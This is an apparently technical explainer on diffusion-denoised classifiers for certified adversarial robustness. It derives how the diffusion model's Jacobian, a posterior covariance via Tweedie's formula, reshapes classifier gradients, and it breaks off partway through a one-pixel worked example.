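# Gradients through diffusion-denoised classifiers and what they inherit from the score model

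## What is a diffusion-denoised classifier, and how is its gradient taken?

A diffusion-denoised classifier labels images using two existing networks. The first is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which has learned to remove random noise from images. The second is an ordinary classifier that has learned to label clean images. The system adds random noise to an image, denoises the noisy copy with a single pass of the diffusion model, and gives the result to the classifier. Researchers developed this method to defend against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels them. The added noise overwhelms the attacker's change, and the diffusion model then restores an image that the classifier can label.

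The input gradient of a classifier is the derivative of its log-probability for a class with respect to the pixels of its input. It gives the direction of pixel change that raises the log-probability fastest, and it has one number for every pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image. For an ordinary classifier, this image usually looks like static. For classifiers hardened against adversarial examples, a person can often recognise features of the class in the image, and researchers call such a gradient perceptually aligned. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) reported in *DiffAug* that diffusion-denoised classifiers also have perceptually aligned gradients, even when the classifier inside has not been hardened. The diffusion model may explain this, since the gradient passes through it on the way back to the pixels.

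### The score, the denoiser and Tweedie's formula

A noisy image x̃ = x + δ is a clean image x plus Gaussian noise δ, drawn independently for each pixel value with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. Noisy images made this way from all natural images have a probability density p_σ. The score at noise level σ is the gradient of the log of this density with respect to the noisy image, ∇ log p_σ(x̃). It points towards more probable noisy images.

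A denoiser is a network that takes a noisy image x̃ and estimates E[x | x̃], the average of all clean images x that could have produced x̃, weighted by their probability given x̃. Training the network to minimize squared error leads it toward this average because no other estimate has a smaller expected squared error.

Tweedie's formula connects the two:

D(x̃) = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

Here D(x̃) is the ideal denoised image. The formula holds because the density of noisy images is a sum of Gaussians, one centred on each clean image. For the Gaussian centred on a clean image x, the gradient of the log-density at x̃ is (x − x̃)/σ², which points towards x. The score is the gradient of the log of the whole density, and it equals the average of these gradients, each weighted by the probability that x̃ came from that Gaussian. It is therefore the average displacement from the noisy image to its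 possible clean originals, divided by σ². Multiplying the score by σ² and adding x̃ gives the average of those originals.

Suppose images have one pixel and there are only two clean images, −1 and +1, which are equally common. At σ = 1, a noisy value of 0.5 came from +1 with probability 0.73 and from −1 with probability 0.27, so the denoised value is 0.46, which matches neither clean image. At σ = 0.5, the same noisy value is even more likely to have come from +1, and the denoised value is 0.96. Real denoised images are likewise sharp when the noise leaves little doubt about the original, and blurred when many originals remain possible.

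Most diffusion models output an estimate of the noise, from which the clean image is computed. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) writes the denoised image as the noisy image minus σ times the predicted noise. Comparing this with Tweedie's formula shows that the predicted noise is the score times −σ. The noise predictor, denoiser and score model are therefore the same network with different scalings. This relation between noise and score holds exactly only if the network is perfectly trained, so it is approximate in practice.

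### The pipeline

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard version of the system, which they named diffusion denoised smoothing, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Salman and colleagues had already put denoisers in front of pretrained classifiers in 2020, but they trained the denoisers for that purpose. Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier without retraining either. For ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter BEiT classifier.

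One technical mismatch needs fixing first. The defence works with an image plus noise, x + δ. A diffusion model expects the image to shrink as the noise grows: at timestep t of its noise schedule, its input has the form √α·x + √(1−α)·ε, where ε is Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and α falls from near 1 to near 0 as t rises. Multiplying x + δ by √α gives noise of variance ασ², and this equals the expected 1 − α exactly when (1 − α)/α = σ². The procedure is then:

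1. Choose σ, and find the timestep at which (1 − α)/α = σ². Because α only falls, there is one answer. For σ = 0.5 it is the timestep with α = 0.8, and for σ = 1 the one with α = 0.5.
2. Draw Gaussian noise δ at level σ and add it to the input image.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α.
4. Run the diffusion model once at the chosen timestep, and compute from its output the estimate of the clean image.
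5. Give that estimate to the classifier.

A diffusion model does better here than a denoiser trained only for the noise level in use, evidently because training at other noise levels improves denoising at that one. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, by training seven diffusion models on different ranges of noise. At σ = 0.5, an off-the-shelf classifier labelled 60.1% of denoised images correctly when the denoiser was trained on only that noise level, 68.1% when it was trained on three levels, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

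### The majority vote and its certificate

The result of a single run of the pipeline depends on one random noise draw, so the complete defence repeats the run many times with fresh noise and returns the most frequent label. It abstains if a standard binomial test indicates that this label's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance.

This voting scheme is randomized smoothing, and a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 gives it a guarantee. Let p be the probability that a fresh noise draw yields the winning label. If p exceeds one half, then no change to the input with Euclidean length below

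R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A label that wins 84% of draws has a certified radius of about σ, and one that wins 99% has a radius of about 2.3σ. The guarantee covers any perturbation inside the radius, as *RRISE* (2026) stresses, whereas a defence that has merely survived known attacks may fail against the next one.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certifier draws thousands of samples and uses a lower confidence bound on p instead. The certificate is therefore correct with high probability, typically 99.9%. The number of samples also limits the certified radius. With 10,000 draws at that confidence level, even a unanimous vote certifies only about 3.2σ. The certificate applies only to the label that wins the vote, so individual draws may give other labels, and it does not constrain the gradients.

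The radii are visually small. On a 224-by-224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale. An attacker may instead concentrate the change in a few pixels, where it would be visible.

### Certified accuracy, from 2022 to 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result by any method, and 54.3% at radius 1.0. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3.0 they reached 13.1%, while the best classifier trained specially for noise reached 23.4%.

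The diffusion model accounts for less of this success than the headline result suggests. Its main benefit is that it lets a strong modern classifier be used without retraining. Choi and colleagues ran the same pipeline with a ResNet-50, a much older and smaller classifier, and got 49.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 33.2% at radius 1.0. A ResNet-50 trained directly on noisy images reached 48.6% and 37.0% at the same radii.

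Later gains have come largely from adapting the classifier to denoised images. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) adjusted about 1% of the parameters of a smaller classifier and excluded from training any denoised image that no longer resembled its class. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead searched for noise draws that the denoiser handles badly, then trained the classifier on the resulting images.

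| Work | Classifier | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT large, untouched | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| Jang and colleagues | ViT-B/16, lightly finetuned | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base, untouched | 100 | 62% | 54% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base, finetuned | 100 | 74% | 64% |

The 74% is the highest figure in the table, but with 100 test images its standard error is about four points, so the difference from 71.9% could be due to chance. The comparison within that study is more informative because only the finetuning differs.

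The main alternative to smoothing limits how fast a network's output can change with its input, which gives a certificate with no sampling and no chance of error. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1.0, a record for such methods but far below the smoothing results. Some 2026 work on smoothing tries to reduce the computation needed for each certificate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) achieves higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and is nearly ten times faster, and *RRISE* aims to predict the radius without the many passes per image.

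### Why one pass?

Diffusion models normally generate images in tens to thousands of small steps. At each step the model estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current noisy image and some fresh noise, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level. One-shot denoising stops after the first estimate.

Many denoising steps give far better results than one when generating images from scratch, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better for restoring a particular image. At σ = 1.0, the one-step images were blurry but mostly faithful, while the many-step images were photorealistic but often showed something other than the original. Their explanation is that the first step already has all the available information about the original, and adding fresh noise at later steps can only destroy some of it. The model then replaces what was lost with invented detail.

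*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved that an ideal many-step process with fresh noise returns a random draw from the clean images compatible with the noisy one. An image's probability of being drawn is proportional to how common it is and increases with its closeness to the noisy image. One pass returns the average of those images, weighted by these probabilities. In the one-pixel example at σ = 1, one pass always gives 0.46, while the many-step process gives the correct value, +1, in 73% of runs and the wrong value, −1, in the other 27%. Both +1 and −1 are realistic images.

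This also suggests a remedy, which is to run the many-step process repeatedly and take a vote among the classifier's predictions. Xiao and colleagues did so and reported an average improvement of 7% in ImageNet certified accuracy over earlier methods. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results for the share of 250 ImageNet images that received any certificate. At σ = 1.0, one pass certified 62.0%, against 57.6% for many steps and 61.6% for many steps with five votes. At σ = 1.5, one pass fell to 38.4%, while the five-vote version certified 45.6%. One pass seems better at moderate noise, but a poor choice when the average it produces is too blurred to classify.

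A single denoising pass can also change the subject of a picture. Jang and colleagues show images denoised in one step at σ = 1.0 that have lost their original class, and some of the dog images that Sastry and colleagues denoised resemble buildings.

Much of the accuracy lost in many-step denoising appears to come from the randomness rather than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic many-step sampler, which adds no fresh noise and uses 18 steps and 35 network evaluations. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, a Wide-ResNet classifier labelled 53.8% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 35.8% after one-shot denoising. These are accuracies on denoised images, not certified accuracies. For a vision transformer pretrained on far more data, the figures were 54.0% and 50.8%, so much of the Wide-ResNet's lower accuracy after one-shot denoising was probably due to limited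 training on blurred images. *Consistency Purification* (2024) replaces the one-shot diffusion denoiser with a consistency model, a network trained to reach the end of a deterministic sampler's path in one evaluation, and certifies more images on CIFAR-10 and a 64-pixel version of ImageNet. One-shot diffusion denoising is therefore convenient but not always the most accurate choice. It is also useful for studying gradients because its output is a fixed function of the noisy image, and Tweedie's formula relates that function to the score.

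### Three gradients

We write ℓ(u) for the log-probability that the off-the-shelf classifier gives to a chosen class, given an input image u. The caption "classifier gradient" could refer to any of three different gradients, all of which have the shape of an image.

The classifier's gradient at the denoised image is ∇ℓ(u), evaluated at u = D(x + δ). It describes how the log-probability changes as the denoised image changes. The denoiser's output determines where the gradient is evaluated, but the gradient does not include the denoiser's derivative. It may look like static, as the gradients of ordinary classifiers do.

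The chained gradient is the derivative of ℓ(D(x + δ)) with respect to the input x, with the noise draw δ held fixed. By the chain rule, it equals the classifier's gradient at the denoised image multiplied by the transposed denoiser Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the denoised image with respect to the noisy one. Software computes it by backpropagation through both networks. Sastry and colleagues reported perceptual alignment for this gradient and displayed it for single noisy images. Hedayatnia and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the noise, which gives the chained gradient up to a constant factor, and follow it to find noise draws that mislead the classifier.

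The averaged chained gradient is the mean of the chained gradient over many draws of δ. It is a gradient for the input image rather than for one noisy copy. Averaging cancels features specific to single draws, so the result may look cleaner for that reason alone. Comparing one classifier's averaged gradient with another's single-draw gradient would therefore be unfair.

The gradient depends on whether one averages log-probabilities or probabilities over the draws. Averaging the chained gradients gives the gradient of the average log-probability, which weights every draw equally. If one averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm, the gradient weights each draw by the probability it gives to the class. For two draws that give the class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this second method weights their chained gradients nine to one. Backpropagating directly through the majority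 vote gives a zero gradient, because for a fixed draw, almost every tiny change to the pixels leaves the winning label the same.

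## What does the denoiser do to the classifier's gradient?

With J for the denoiser Jacobian and x̃ = x + δ for the noisy image, the chained gradient is

g = Jᵀ ∇ℓ(D(x̃))

The denoiser multiplies the classifier's gradient by a matrix, and Sastry and colleagues found in their experiments that this multiplication introduces the perceptual alignment. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the matrix would have about 23 billion entries, but backpropagation computes its product with the gradient without forming the matrix.

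### The Jacobian is a covariance

Tweedie's formula writes the ideal denoiser as D(x̃) = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃). Differentiating both terms with respect to x̃ gives

J = I + σ² H(x̃)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the log-density, the matrix of its second derivatives, which makes it the derivative of the score. A Hessian is symmetric, which makes J symmetric too, and for an ideal denoiser the transpose in the chain rule changes nothing.

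The same matrix has a statistical meaning, which follows from the definition of D(x̃) as the average clean image given x̃:

1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean image x given x̃ is p(x | x̃) = p(x) N(x̃; x, σ²I) / p_σ(x̃), where p(x) measures how common x is and N is the Gaussian density of the noise.
2. Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to x̃. The term p(x) drops out, the Gaussian contributes (x − x̃)/σ², and the denominator contributes minus the score. Hence ∇ log p(x | x̃) = (x − x̃)/σ² − ∇ log p_σ(x̃).
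3. By Tweedie's formula the score equals (D(x̃) − x̃)/σ². Substituting this leaves ∇ log p(x | x̃) = (x − D(x̃))/σ².
4. The denoised image is D(x̃) = ∫ x p(x | x̃) dx. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so J = E[x (x − D(x̃))ᵀ | x̃] / σ².
5. The deviations x − D(x̃) average to zero, so subtracting D(x̃) from the remaining x changes nothing. The expectation is then the posterior covariance, which describes how the clean images compatible with x̃ vary around their average:

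J = Cov[x | x̃] / σ²

The intuition for step 3 is that nudging the noisy image in some direction makes the candidate clean images on that side of the average more probable and those on the other side less probable. The average moves far if these images vary widely in that direction, and hardly at all if they vary little.

In the one-pixel example, with clean images −1 and +1, a noisy value of 0.5 gave the denoised value 0.46 at σ = 1. The posterior variance is 1 − 0.46² = 0.79, and dividing by σ² = 1 gives J = 0.79, so raising the noisy value by 0.01 raises the denoised value by 0.0079. For the same noisy value at σ = 0.5, the posterior variance falls to 0.07 and J is 0.07/0.25 = 0.28. At a noisy value of exactly 0, the two originals are equally likely and the posterior variance is 1. With σ = 0.5 this gives J = 4, so the denoiser magnifies small changes fourfold as its estimate moves from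 one original towards the other.

Sastry and colleagues proved the identity as Theorem 4.1 of the *DiffAug* paper and used it to explain why the gradients look like the object. Their contribution was to apply the identity to a classifier's gradient; the statistics behind it are older. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, derive the same expression for the Jacobian and trace the underlying formula for the average to Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961. *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* (2021) extended Tweedie's formula to covariances and higher moments and called the extension "a less widely known fact". *Spatially Adaptive Noise Injection* (2026) connects the identity to a general result by Dytso and colleagues on how conditional averages change under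 Gaussian noise.

### What the eigenvalues mean

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and it scales each one by a factor called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector of J is a pattern of pixel values, and its eigenvalue is the posterior variance in that direction divided by the noise variance. Multiplying by J therefore weakens the classifier's gradient in directions where the candidates agree, and keeps or strengthens it in directions where they differ.

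Variances cannot be negative, so no eigenvalue of an ideal J is below zero. An eigenvalue can exceed 1, but only where the log-density of noisy images curves upwards, as it does in the valley between two likely originals. Sastry and colleagues describe the effect as stretching the gradient along the principal directions of the posterior covariance. This is accurate for the covariance itself, but after division by σ², many directions only shrink less than others, and this unequal shrinking changes how the gradient looks.

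A good denoiser must shrink the gradient a great deal in most directions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that the ideal denoiser's expected squared error is σ² times the expected sum of its Jacobian's eigenvalues. Before denoising, the expected squared error is σ² per pixel value, so if denoising removes 95% of it, the eigenvalues must average 0.05. A good denoiser is therefore locally close to a projection onto a small number of directions, which depend on the noisy image.

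### The scale factor in variance-preserving models

The standard pipeline uses a variance-preserving diffusion model, whose input is the noisy image x + δ scaled by √α. *Spatially Adaptive Noise Injection* derives that differentiating the clean estimate with respect to this scaled input multiplies the posterior covariance by √α/(1 − α) instead of 1/σ². Other conventions give other factors. *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) and the theorem in *DiffAug* also scale the clean estimate by √α before differentiating it. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) uses flow-matching models, whose input is t times the clean image plus (1 − t) times the noise.

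| Output | Input | Jacobian | When σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean estimate | x + δ | Cov / σ² | 4 Cov |
| Clean estimate | √α (x + δ) | √α/(1 − α) Cov | 4.47 Cov |
| √α × clean estimate | √α (x + δ) | α/(1 − α) Cov | 4 Cov |
| Clean estimate | t (x + δ), flow matching | t/(1 − t)² Cov | 6 Cov |

Differentiating through the whole pipeline, back to the original pixels, gives a gradient with the factor 1/σ² in every convention. Scaling the noisy image by √α contributes another factor of √α to the chain rule, so the product is α/(1 − α), which equals 1/σ² at the pipeline's timestep. Differentiating only back to the scaled image gives a gradient with the same pattern that is 12% larger at σ = 0.5.

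### The score's value and the score's derivative

Writing s for the score and substituting both of its roles into the chain rule gives, for an ideal denoiser,

g = [I + σ² H(x̃)] ∇ℓ(x̃ + σ² s(x̃))

The score's value appears inside the parentheses and moves the noisy image to the denoised image, where the classifier's gradient is evaluated. The score's derivative, H, appears in the matrix and reshapes that gradient. The formula does not add the score to the classifier's gradient. If the classifier gives every image the same log-probability, ∇ℓ and the chained gradient are both zero, however large the score is.

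Diffusion posterior sampling, by contrast, does add the score. It steers image generation with a reward function evaluated at the denoised image. In *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*, Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) show that the direction of each step contains the score and, as a separate term, the posterior covariance multiplied by the gradient of the reward. If the reward is a classifier's log-probability, this second term is the chained gradient up to a constant. The sampler needs both terms because the chained gradient pulls towards the class but has no general pull towards likely images.

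Two denoisers can also produce nearly the same outputs but have different derivatives. Graikos and colleagues compared three pretrained ImageNet denoisers that work on compressed representations of images, using 100 validation images at each noise level. The denoising errors were almost indistinguishable, but the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian increased from the smallest model to the best image generator, most clearly at high and middle noise levels. Placing the same classifier behind each of these denoisers could therefore give similar accuracy but noticeably different gradients. The covariance identity holds exactly only for an ideal denoiser, and a trained denoiser's Jacobian is not even perfectly symmetric.

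### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an image is a point in two dimensions, and clean images follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with variance 4 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. They form a long, thin strip, which is a simple stand-in for the data manifold, the thin, curved set near which natural images are assumed to lie. Adding noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 increases each variance by 0.25, so noisy images have variances 4.25 and 0.26.

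The score at a noisy point (x₁, x₂) is (−x₁/4.25, −x₂/0.26). Its derivative H is a diagonal matrix with entries −1/4.25 and −1/0.26, so the eigenvalues of J are

1 − 0.25/4.25 = 0.94 and 1 − 0.25/0.26 = 0.038

The covariance gives the same answer. The posterior variances are 0.235 and 0.0096, and dividing them by 0.25 gives 0.94 and 0.038.

Suppose the classifier's gradient at the denoised point is (1, 10). It points mostly across the strip, a direction in which clean images hardly vary, as it might for a classifier sensitive to imperceptible changes. The chained gradient is about (0.94, 0.38). The component along the strip is almost unchanged, but the component across it is smaller by a factor of 26, so the gradient is now 22 degrees from the strip instead of 84. Moving the noisy point by 0.1 across the strip moves the denoised point by only 0.0038. With a slope of 10, this raises the log-probability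 by 0.038, compared with 1 without the denoiser.

At the noisy point (1, 0.1), the score is about (−0.24, −0.38). It points mostly across the strip, towards the centre line, whereas the chained gradient points mostly along the strip. (The 0.38 in both is a coincidence.) This point is unusually close to the centre line for this noise level. At a more typical distance of 0.5, the score is (−0.24, −1.9), which points almost straight across the strip.

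The score and the chained gradient can also change independently. Moving the noisy point to the origin makes the score zero, but J is the same everywhere for a Gaussian, so a classifier with a constant gradient still has the chained gradient (0.94, 0.38). If the classifier has two classes, switching to the other class reverses the direction of both its gradient and the chained gradient but leaves the score unchanged.

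### From two dimensions to pixels

The axes of the example stand for patterns spread over many pixels. Mahajan and colleagues analyse a simple case of this kind, a flat region such as clear sky in which N pixels share one unknown brightness. Let b be the standard deviation of that brightness across clean images. Every entry of the Jacobian within the region is then k/N, where

k = N b² / (N b² + σ²)

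Multiplying by this matrix replaces each value of the classifier's gradient in the region with k times the average over the region. With 100 pixels, b = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, k is 0.94, the same as along the strip, because the variance along the direction of uniform brightness change is N b² = 4. If the classifier's gradient in the region is independent random values with standard deviation 1, their average is typically about 0.1 in size. The denoiser therefore turns this static into a faint uniform tint, without any change to the classifier.

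The Jacobian can also suppress the gradient in part of an image. When a diffusion model has memorised part of a training image, the candidates for that part all show the same stored content, so their variance vanishes and the corresponding rows of J fall towards zero. Mahajan and colleagues computed full Jacobians for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and for a diffusion transformer. The rows summed to about 1 in ordinary generated content and to less in copied regions. A chained gradient would be weak in a copied region even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

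### When the noise is small

Tangent directions at a point on the data manifold run along it, turning one natural image into another, while normal directions lead off it. In *Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems using Manifold Constraints*, Chung, Sim and colleagues (2022) proved that the ideal denoiser acts locally as an orthogonal projection onto the manifold, assuming that the manifold is locally flat and that images are spread evenly over it. So the denoiser's Jacobian has eigenvalue 1 in every tangent direction and 0 in every normal direction.

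Research on reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, such as photographs with missing pixels, has shown that the gradient of the mismatch between the measurement and the denoised image lies entirely in directions tangent to the manifold. The same algebra applies when a classifier's log-probability replaces the mismatch, so the gradient through the denoiser is the part of the classifier's gradient that runs along the manifold.

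Under these assumptions, images are equally common everywhere along the manifold, so the density of noisy images changes only with distance from it. Chung and colleagues conclude that the score has only a normal component, which points straight back to the manifold. The chained gradient has only tangent components, so the two are perpendicular when the projection is exact.

As the noise vanishes, a curved manifold gives the same limit. Porteous and colleagues derive this by noting that a small enough piece of a smooth surface is nearly flat. The candidates have variance σ² in the tangent directions, so dividing by σ² gives eigenvalues of 1. The surface curves away from its tangent plane by an amount proportional to the square of the distance travelled. The candidates' variance in the normal directions is therefore proportional to σ⁴, which still tends to zero after division by σ².

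The size of the correction depends on the manifold's reach, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) finds that, with no shrinking of the image, the normal eigenvalues are at most of order σ² divided by the square of the reach. The tangent eigenvalues differ from 1 by an amount of the order of the noisy image's distance from the manifold divided by the reach. Porteous and colleagues state the limit for all points within the reach, but the limit needs this tangent correction at points away from a curved manifold. For example, if a point is 0.8 from the centre of a circle of radius 1, moving it sideways moves its projection onto the circle 1.25 times as far.

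For real images, the limit is only a rough guide. Chung and colleagues show that noisy images concentrate at a distance from the manifold of about σ times the square root of the number of normal directions. For a 224-by-224 colour image at σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, that is about 194, the distance between a uniform mid-grey image and a black one. Nobody knows the reach of natural images, so it is hard to justify calling this distance small by comparison. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on artificial images with a known manifold. The networks came close to projecting onto the tangent directions but kept some content outside them.

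Real data also have some thickness, so the two-dimensional example uses a strip. The table shows how the classifier gradient (1, 10) changes over a range of noise levels.

| σ | Eigenvalue along the strip | Eigenvalue across the strip | Chained gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | (1.00, 9.9) |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | (1.00, 5.0) |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.038 | (0.94, 0.38) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | (0.50, 0.025) |
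| 10 | 0.038 | 0.0001 | (0.038, 0.001) |

At σ = 0.01, the noise is much smaller than the strip's thickness, so the denoiser leaves the classifier's gradient almost unchanged. The "small-noise" projection appears only when σ is well above the thickness (the data's own imperfections) and well below the length.

### When the noise is large

As σ grows, the noisy image carries less and less information about its original. The candidates become simply all natural images, in proportion to how common they are. The denoised image approaches the average of the whole dataset, and the Jacobian approaches the covariance of the whole dataset divided by σ². The chained gradient then becomes

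g ≈ Cov[x] ∇ℓ(E[x]) / σ²

None of these terms depends on the input, so every photograph gets the same gradient for a given class. That gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/σ² and favours the directions in which images vary most overall, such as broad changes in brightness. Published figures may not show the shrinkage. Sastry and colleagues, for instance, rescale each gradient to fill the display range.

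At intermediate noise levels, the denoiser suppresses some patterns in the gradient more than others. For Gaussian data with variance v in some direction, the corresponding eigenvalue of the denoiser's Jacobian is v/(v + σ²), which falls to one half when σ² equals v. Fine detail has little variance, so it fades at much lower noise levels than coarse structure. A smoother gradient at higher noise may therefore reflect only the loss of fine detail, with no improvement in what the classifier recognises.

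### What the classifier must supply

The diffusion model that Sastry and colleagues used to denoise ImageNet images was trained without class labels. For a given noisy image, its Jacobian is the same matrix for all 1,000 classes, so every difference between the chained gradients of two classes comes from the classifier. Along each eigenvector, J multiplies the classifier's component by a number that is zero or positive. It can weaken or strengthen the component, but it cannot reverse it or create one where the classifier has none. (A diffusion model conditioned on a class label would be different, since its posterior covariance would depend on the label.)

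The covariance formula separates the two contributions. It lets one write the chained gradient as an average over the candidate clean images:

g = E[c(x) (x − D(x̃)) | x̃] / σ², where c(x) = ∇ℓ(D(x̃)) · (x − D(x̃))

The number c(x) is the change in log-probability, estimated from the classifier's gradient, when x replaces the denoised image. Each candidate image supplied by the denoiser contributes its difference from the average image, weighted by c(x).

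In the simplest case only two clean images are possible, a with probability q and b with probability 1 − q. The formula reduces to

g = q(1 − q) [∇ℓ(D(x̃)) · (a − b)] (a − b) / σ²

For any classifier, this is the difference image a − b multiplied by a number, and the classifier affects only the number's sign and size. If a shows a dog and b a cat, the chained gradient for the class "dog" looks like the dog minus the cat, or the reverse. A classifier with random weights would almost always produce the same picture, with an even chance of the wrong sign. A recognisable object in the gradient is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned what the object looks like.

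The location of a bright area in the gradient is also a poor guide to which pixels of the denoised image the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier's gradient at the denoised image is zero everywhere except at one pixel value. The chained gradient is then proportional to one column of the posterior covariance, which describes how every pixel varies with that one. If the pixel lies on the uncertain outline of an ear, the whole outline may appear in the gradient, although the classifier responds directly to only one point on it. This is still the correct gradient of the complete pipeline, because changing any part of the noisy outline changes the denoised pixel.

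J can also suppress components that are useful for classification. If two species differ only in a fine texture that the denoiser reconstructs the same way for every nearby noisy image, the posterior variance of that texture is close to zero. The chained gradient will then have almost no component along the texture, even if the classifier relies on it entirely.

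## Is the result the gradient of an ideal classifier of noisy images?

An ideal classifier of noisy images would give the true probability that the clean original of a noisy image x̃ belongs to a class. If dogs make up 30% of the clean images compatible with x̃, weighted by how probable each one is, the ideal classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.3. The chained gradient generally differs from the gradient of this classifier's log-probability, which would be easy to interpret. They differ because a diffusion-denoised classifier averages the possible clean images before classifying, while the ideal classifier classifies each one and then averages the probabilities.

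### The ideal gradient is a difference of scores

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given a noisy image is p(y | x̃) = p_σ(x̃ | y) p(y) / p_σ(x̃), where p_σ(x̃ | y) is the density of noisy images made only from images of class y. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to x̃ removes p(y), which does not depend on the image:

∇ log p(y | x̃) = ∇ log p_σ(x̃ | y) − ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

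The ideal gradient is therefore the class-conditional score minus the ordinary, unconditional score. Tweedie's formula turns each score into a denoised image. Let D_y(x̃) be the average of the clean images of class y that are compatible with x̃. The noisy image cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

∇ log p(y | x̃) = (D_y(x̃) − D(x̃)) / σ²

The ideal classifier's gradient is the denoised image computed with the class known, minus the denoised image computed without it, divided by the noise variance. If the class adds nothing to what the noisy image already shows, the gradient is zero. Adding this gradient to the unconditional score gives the class-conditional score, so guidance with an ideal classifier would turn an unconditional diffusion model into an exact generator of one class.

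### Averaging before or after classification

The label depends only on the clean image, so the ideal probability is an average over the possible originals:

p(y | x̃) = E[p(y | x) | x̃]

The diffusion-denoised classifier instead computes p(y | D(x̃)), the class probability at the average image. Even a classifier that is perfect on clean images gives a different answer this way, because the average of several clean images may not be a clean image.

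The two gradients have similar formulas. Differentiating the ideal log-probability, with the rule for the derivative of p(x | x̃) from the previous section, gives

∇ log p(y | x̃) = E[w(x) (x − D(x̃)) | x̃] / σ², where w(x) = p(y | x) / p(y | x̃)

The chained gradient is the same average with the weight c(x) = ∇ℓ(D(x̃)) · (x − D(x̃)) in place of w(x). The ideal weight w(x) depends on the class probability of the candidate x itself, while c(x) extrapolates linearly from the classifier's slope at the average image D(x̃).

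Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived the exact gradient for any function of the clean image and showed that evaluating the function at the average image does not give it in general. Two approximations lead from the exact gradient to the chained one:

1. The weight w(x) is the exponential of ℓ(x) − log p(y | x̃), if the classifier is perfect on clean images. Replace the exponential e^z with 1 + z, which is accurate when z is small.
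2. Replace ℓ(x) with its straight-line approximation around the average image, ℓ(D(x̃)) + ∇ℓ(D(x̃)) · (x − D(x̃)).

The constant terms contribute nothing because the deviations x − D(x̃) average to zero, so only c(x) remains. The gradients therefore agree to first order when the class's log-probability is nearly linear over the plausible clean images and varies by much less than 1 among them.

The chained gradient is exact in two cases. The first is when the possible clean images follow a Gaussian distribution and the log-probability is linear over them. Conditioning on the class then moves their average by exactly Cov[x | x̃] ∇ℓ, however steep the slope. The two-dimensional strip in the previous section, with its constant classifier gradient, is an example. The second is when the probability itself is linear in the image, because the probability at the average image then equals the average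 probability. Real classifiers satisfy neither condition well, since their probabilities level off near 0 and 1.

Lu and colleagues compared three ways of guiding a diffusion model, in two-dimensional examples and in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from recorded data. Guidance trained to match the exact gradient worked best, followed by guidance from the average of the log-probability-like function, and then the one-point version. They suggest that the order of operations explains this ranking. Averaging before applying a nonlinear function gives a different result from averaging afterwards, and the error depends on how complex the function is. The second method only swaps the order of averaging and taking a logarithm, which is a simple function. The one-point version also swaps the order of averaging and applying the guiding function, which may be far more complex.

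### A worked example

In the one-pixel example, the clean values −1 and +1 are equally common. If the target class contains only +1 and σ = 1, knowing the class determines the clean value, so D_y(x̃) = 1. The ordinary denoised value is D(x̃) = tanh(x̃), so the ideal gradient is 1 − tanh(x̃).

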